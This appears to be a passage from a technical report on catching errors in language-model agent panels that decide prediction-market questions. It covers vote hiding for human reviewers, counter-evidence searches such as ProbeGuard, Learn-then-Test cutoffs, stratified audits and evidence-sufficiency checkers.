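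If nine advisers are each right 82% of the time, the probability that at least two vote each way is about 50%, but their majority would be right about 99% of the time. A reviewer who didn't know this might distrust a sound 7-2 vote. With three advisers the probability is zero, because there can't be two on each side. Shared errors among real agents would lower both the 50% and the 99%.

Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing several ways to present the votes: each adviser's answer, the answers with the vote margin and an estimated confidence, or one combined answer with access to the rest. Their paper is theoretical and does not test these formats on people. For escalated questions, an operator should also test hiding the votes until the reviewer has answered.

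On the current evidence, that option seems the safest default. The reviewer would first see the question, the contract terms, the packet and any gap an abstaining agent had identified, such as "no source from after March 19". The program would withhold the votes and the agents' arguments for YES or NO. After the reviewer entered an answer, the program would show the votes and how often that pattern had been right, and the reviewer could then revise the answer.

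Having reviewers answer before they see the panel's votes takes longer than having them approve a suggested answer, but it keeps their first judgement independent of the panel's. The operator can also record how often reviewers are right on their own and whether seeing the votes improves their answers. Kalshi has a similar safeguard, in which a second employee decides independently of the first.

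## Checks on unanimous answers when no model abstains

If all three agents give the same wrong answer and none abstains, the program needs another way to detect the error. It can look for evidence against the answer, send a random sample of answers to people for review, or check the documents before the panel votes.

### Eight samples that agree

*Unanimously Wrong* describes ProbeGuard, a system that searches for evidence against unanimous answers to medical exam questions. ProbeGuard builds on an existing program that samples eight answers, each with written reasons, from a single model with 8 billion parameters. The program stops if all eight answers agree. Otherwise, it retrieves medical documents and has the model answer again, for up to eight rounds.

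The table shows the first-round results for the main model, Qwen3-8B.

| Question set | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. That is close to the market study's 11.7%, but the eight answers to each question came from one model rather than a panel of different models. The model also answered from memory in the first round, so its mistakes did not come from gaps in an evidence packet.

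### Whether the stated reasons support one another

ProbeGuard first compares the reasons behind the eight matching answers. It assumes that a model which knows the answer will keep giving the same explanation, while one that is repeating a misconception will make up a new justification each time. The comparison has three steps:

1. From the last five sentences of each explanation, the program keeps up to three that contain a word such as "therefore" or "correct". If none does, it keeps the final sentence.
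2. A separate language model estimates eᵢⱼ, the probability that conclusion i implies conclusion j.
3. For each of the 28 pairs, the program takes the lower of the two directions, then averages the results.

The score is therefore

RSE = mean of min(eᵢⱼ, eⱼᵢ) over all pairs i < j.

If one conclusion implies another with probability 0.9 but the second implies the first with a probability of only 0.3, the pair scores 0.3. RSE stands for "rationale semantic entropy", a confusing name because a high score means that the reasons agree.

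This score is only slightly better than chance at separating right unanimous answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on MMLU-Pro medicine. One likely explanation is that models that make the same mistake often make it for the same reason. *LLMs as a Jury* examined six questions that four models had all got wrong and judged four of the questions to be genuine shared errors. On each of those four questions, the models failed for the same reason, such as making the same wrong assumption in a physics problem.

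Matching reasons would probably be even weaker evidence on a market panel, because the agents read the same articles. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a news feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the system used a majority vote or a judge that could read the original material. The paper suggests recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent has added.

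### Searching for evidence against the answer

ProbeGuard's second signal comes from a search for counter-evidence. The program tells the model that everyone chose the same answer and has it write two to four search queries that might turn up evidence against it. It retrieves up to eight documents and samples eight new answers with those documents in the prompt. The instructions are to reconsider the answer but change it only if the evidence warrants it. The keep rate is

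κ = (new answers that match the original) / 8.

An answer counts as flipped if it no longer has a majority among the eight new ones.

In one example, a patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke. All eight samples named the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital, and none of the explanations took the hospital stay into account. The model wrote search queries about pneumonia caught in hospital, and with the results, all eight samples changed to the right answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*.

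Across MedQA, MMLU-Pro medicine and MedMCQA, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. To find out what caused the flips, the researchers repeated the MedQA test with parts of the procedure changed.

| Documents | Instruction | Wrong answers that flipped | Right answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence | Reconsider critically | 14.0% | 4.2% |
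| Counter-evidence | Neutral | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Unrelated | Reconsider critically | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| None | Reconsider critically | 0% | 0% |

The flips therefore came almost entirely from what the documents said. Telling the model to doubt itself changed no majority at all.

However, the search did not flip 86 of the 100 wrong answers on MedQA. It also flipped about 27 right answers, so only about a third of the flipped answers were wrong. If a program withheld just the flipped answers, the error rate of the answers it gave would fall only from 13.4% to 12.2%.

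The rates also depend on the model. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers much more often, flipping 54.2% of wrong answers but also up to 28.3% of right ones.

The keep rate and RSE work better together than alone, and their combined AUROC was 0.685 on MedQA's unanimous answers. The model's stated confidence scored 0.599 on the same answers, so the extra work helped there. In the market study, average stated confidence already scored about 0.78, which leaves less room for improvement.

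A market panel could use the same idea by running a second search for evidence of the opposite answer. Kota built each search query by adding the question's text to "What is the result of this question". For the Saturday Night Live contract, a query such as "Glen Powell hosts Saturday Night Live" might have found the missing article. Nobody has measured how often such a search would change the votes of agents that have already read ten documents.

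### A guaranteed limit on the error rate

ProbeGuard adds the two standardized scores together and accepts unanimous answers above a cutoff. It chooses the cutoff with a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which provides the guarantee

Pr(risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here risk is the error rate among accepted answers, α is the highest error rate the operator will tolerate, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, set at 5%.

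The procedure uses questions with known answers, called the calibration set. It tries 20 cutoffs, which accept the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of answers. Suppose n answers score above a cutoff and E of them are wrong. The program calculates

p = Pr(Bin(n, α) ≤ E),

the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. A small p is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The program tests 20 cutoffs for unanimous answers and another 20 for answers that became unanimous in later rounds, so it requires p to be at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. It then uses the passing cutoff that accepts the most answers.

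For example, if 200 answers are above the cutoff and the limit is 15%, an error rate at the limit would give 30 errors on average. The cutoff passes only with 15 or fewer errors, so the actual error rate tends to be well below the limit.

With a limit of 15%, ProbeGuard accepted 55.3% of MedQA's unanimous answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. Both figures are averages over 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves. At these rates, ProbeGuard would withhold about 333 of all 746 unanimous answers, including 63 of the 100 wrong ones. Withholding 333 at random would catch about 45 wrong answers.

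The 15% limit is easy to meet, because accepting every unanimous answer would have given a 13.4% error rate. ProbeGuard withheld so many answers partly because the calibration set was too small to show that the rate was below 15%. When the researchers added similar questions to that set, ProbeGuard accepted 89.2%. With a 10% limit, it accepted only 21.9%, even with the larger set.

The guarantee applies to the average across all accepted answers, so it may not hold for a particular topic. In emergency medicine, for example, 19.1% of accepted answers were wrong. The guarantee also requires the calibration questions to be drawn independently from the same population as later questions. When the researchers pooled the calibration questions from MedQA and MMLU-Pro medicine, no cutoff passed at any limit.

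Learn-then-Test works with any score, so a market operator could use it to set a cutoff with a stated level of confidence. In the market study, 12 of the 563 unanimous answers with high confidence were wrong. For an error limit of 5%, this gives a p-value of about 0.0004, which would meet even ProbeGuard's strict requirement. But many of these answers come from the same market and are not independent. If they carried only as much information as half that many independent answers, the p-value would be about 0.012 and the cutoff would fail that requirement.

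### Random audits

An audit has people check a random sample of unanimous answers, whatever the agents' confidence. If the auditors find that a share p̂ of n answers is wrong, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the error rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With 200 audits and the market study's error rate of 11.7%, this gives

0.117 ± 1.96 × √(0.117 × 0.883 / 200) = 0.117 ± 0.045,

or 7.2% to 16.2%. That is the interval for the error rate on similar questions in general. For the market study's own 978 unanimous answers, the margin shrinks by a factor of √(1 − 200/978), because the auditors have already checked a fifth of them. The interval is then 7.7% to 15.7%, or between 76 and 153 wrong answers.

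An audit measures the error rate but doesn't catch most of the errors. Checking 200 of the 978 answers would find about 23 of the 114 wrong ones. The operator would know that roughly 90 more remained, but not which ones.

The estimate may also be too imprecise to show whether review is worthwhile. In the earlier cost example, a review was worthwhile if the answer had more than a 10% chance of being wrong, but the interval from 200 audits includes 10%. It would take about 1,400 audits to show that a rate of 11.7% is above that threshold.

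An operator can get more from the same number of audits by sampling high-confidence and low-confidence answers separately. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, describe the method. If group j contains a share πⱼ of all answers and the auditors find an error rate of p̂ⱼ in its sample, the overall estimate is

p̂ = Σ πⱼp̂ⱼ.

The confidence scores don't have to be accurate, because they are only used to sort the answers into groups. The next table applies this to the market study, where 2% of the unanimous answers with high confidence and 25% of those with low confidence were wrong.

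| How the operator chooses 200 answers | High confidence | Low confidence | Expected errors found | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 978 | about 115 | about 85 | 23 | ±4.0 points |
| In proportion to group size | 115 | 85 | 23 | ±3.7 points |
| More from the low-confidence group | 62 | 138 | 35 | ±3.2 points |

The last version finds 50% more errors and gives a narrower interval. But uneven sampling can also make estimates less accurate. When Choi and colleagues simulated 200 audits of GPT-5.5's exam answers, sampling the same number from each confidence group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for sampling in proportion to group size. Most answers fell into a few large groups, which received too few audits under equal sampling.

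Language models are usually poor substitutes for human auditors. A model that judges answers also makes mistakes, and people have to check some of its judgements to correct for them. On one set of exam questions, Choi and colleagues found that only 6 of 56 pairings of an answering model and a judging model would need fewer human checks than a direct audit, and none would on a set with images.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. Two rounds of labelling by language models had agreed on 1,400 software-security tasks. People reviewed 90 of these without seeing the models' labels and found two labels wrong. After weighting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated an error rate of 0.85%, but warned that this was not an upper bound. The market study's rate was 11.7%, so operators have good reason to audit their own panels instead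 of borrowing a figure from another task.

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong and the panel is right. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that the models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key for 134 of 1,500 questions about images. It prioritizes these questions for human review because either the models or the key could be wrong. Official market outcomes can be wrong too. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a market on whether an agreement would happen, which settled as YES although public evidence showed that the agreement had not happened yet. Auditors should therefore check the evidence as well as comparing the panel's answer with the official one.

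### A separate check on the documents

A program can also check, before any agent votes, whether the documents contain enough evidence to answer the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) presents such a checker, called RINSE. One part checks whether the passages cover everything in the question, another looks for text that could be an answer, and a third uses the internal activity of a small language model as it reads the passages together. RINSE adds up the three parts' scores after adjusting for the number of passages.

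Chen and colleagues tested RINSE on pairs of examples, one with sufficient evidence and one without. RINSE gave the sufficient example the higher score 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A version of GPT-6 called Luna scored 78.4% when asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient.

The most relevant of the six datasets for a market panel consists of invented news events, with needed articles removed from some examples. On this dataset, RINSE scored 77.3% and GPT-6 Luna scored 67.6%. Four methods that relied on an answer the model had already generated scored between 50% and 52%, though they used a much smaller model.

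However, RINSE made only a modest difference as a filter. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models of at most 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. On average, the models still answered 63.6% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Adding RINSE lowered this to 51.1%, but it also lowered the share of answerable questions they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. If 200 of 1,000 questions lacked the evidence, the filter would stop 25 answers to those questions, along with 62 answers to the 800 answerable ones.

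A checker can instead test, after the models answer, whether the documents support the answer. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a checker to label each answer as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. On a benchmark where they had removed or replaced evidence, it had an F1 score of 0.91, against 0.73 for GPT-4o. On other researchers' benchmark of unsupported answers, it scored 0.33, against 0.74 for GPT-4o. A checker that detects artificial gaps may therefore miss natural ones, so an operator should test it on real packets from past questions.

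Checking documents one at a time would not reveal that one is missing. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes that a language model screen each submitted piece of evidence and reject anything irrelevant, incorrect or duplicated. All ten articles in the Glen Powell packet could pass that test, because the problem was a missing article.

### Separate searches for each agent

Giving each agent its own search results could keep some errors from being unanimous, but there seems to be no direct test of this on a voting panel. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) found that agents reading the same document tend to make related mistakes when extracting information from it, so adding more agents that read the same document helps little.

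The closest test of separate evidence is *SpecLook* (2026), in which two models answered 6,294 questions about images. When the second model shared the first one's view of the image, its error rate fell from 18.7% to 15.5%. But the correlation between the two models' errors rose from 0.43 to 0.54, and the share of questions that both got wrong rose by 0.41 percentage points. Better evidence can thus make an agent more accurate while making the panel's hidden errors slightly more common. The effect was small, and image questions differ from news searches, but an operator comparing shared and separate packets should count unanimous errors as well as overall accuracy.

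### Combining these checks with an abstain option

An evidence checker would run before the vote, and a low score could trigger another search. The agents would then vote or abstain, and the program would send split votes, abstentions and low-confidence answers to a person. The program could search for evidence against the remaining unanimous answers and send a random sample of those that survive to auditors.

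Agents should still be able to abstain when they vote again after the second search. An agent that first voted NO because it found no reports might now find one that it can't confirm, and abstaining would record that uncertainty. With only three agents, the program could request human review after any change from the original 3-0 vote. This would catch more errors than waiting for the majority to change, but would also send more correct answers to review.

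The second search may or may not be worth its cost, depending on which checks come before it. Suppose the MedQA flip rates applied to the market study, with the same costs and reviewer error rate as in the earlier example. Testing all 978 unanimous answers would send about 16 wrong answers and 36 right ones to a person. The net saving would be about $1.10 per question tested, which might well exceed the cost of one more search and three more model calls.

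If the program had already sent the low-confidence answers to a person, only 12 errors would remain among 563 answers. The search would catch about two of those errors and trigger reviews of 23 correct answers. Those reviews would cost more than the two errors, even if the search were free. A counter-evidence search this weak is therefore most useful for panels whose confidence scores are missing or unreliable.

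Audits are worth keeping in either case, because only they measure what the other checks miss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that models share. The operator can also add the audited answers to the calibration set for choosing cutoffs, if it accounts for how it sampled them. If auditors record whether each packet contained the deciding fact, the operator can estimate how many unanimous votes should have been abstentions.
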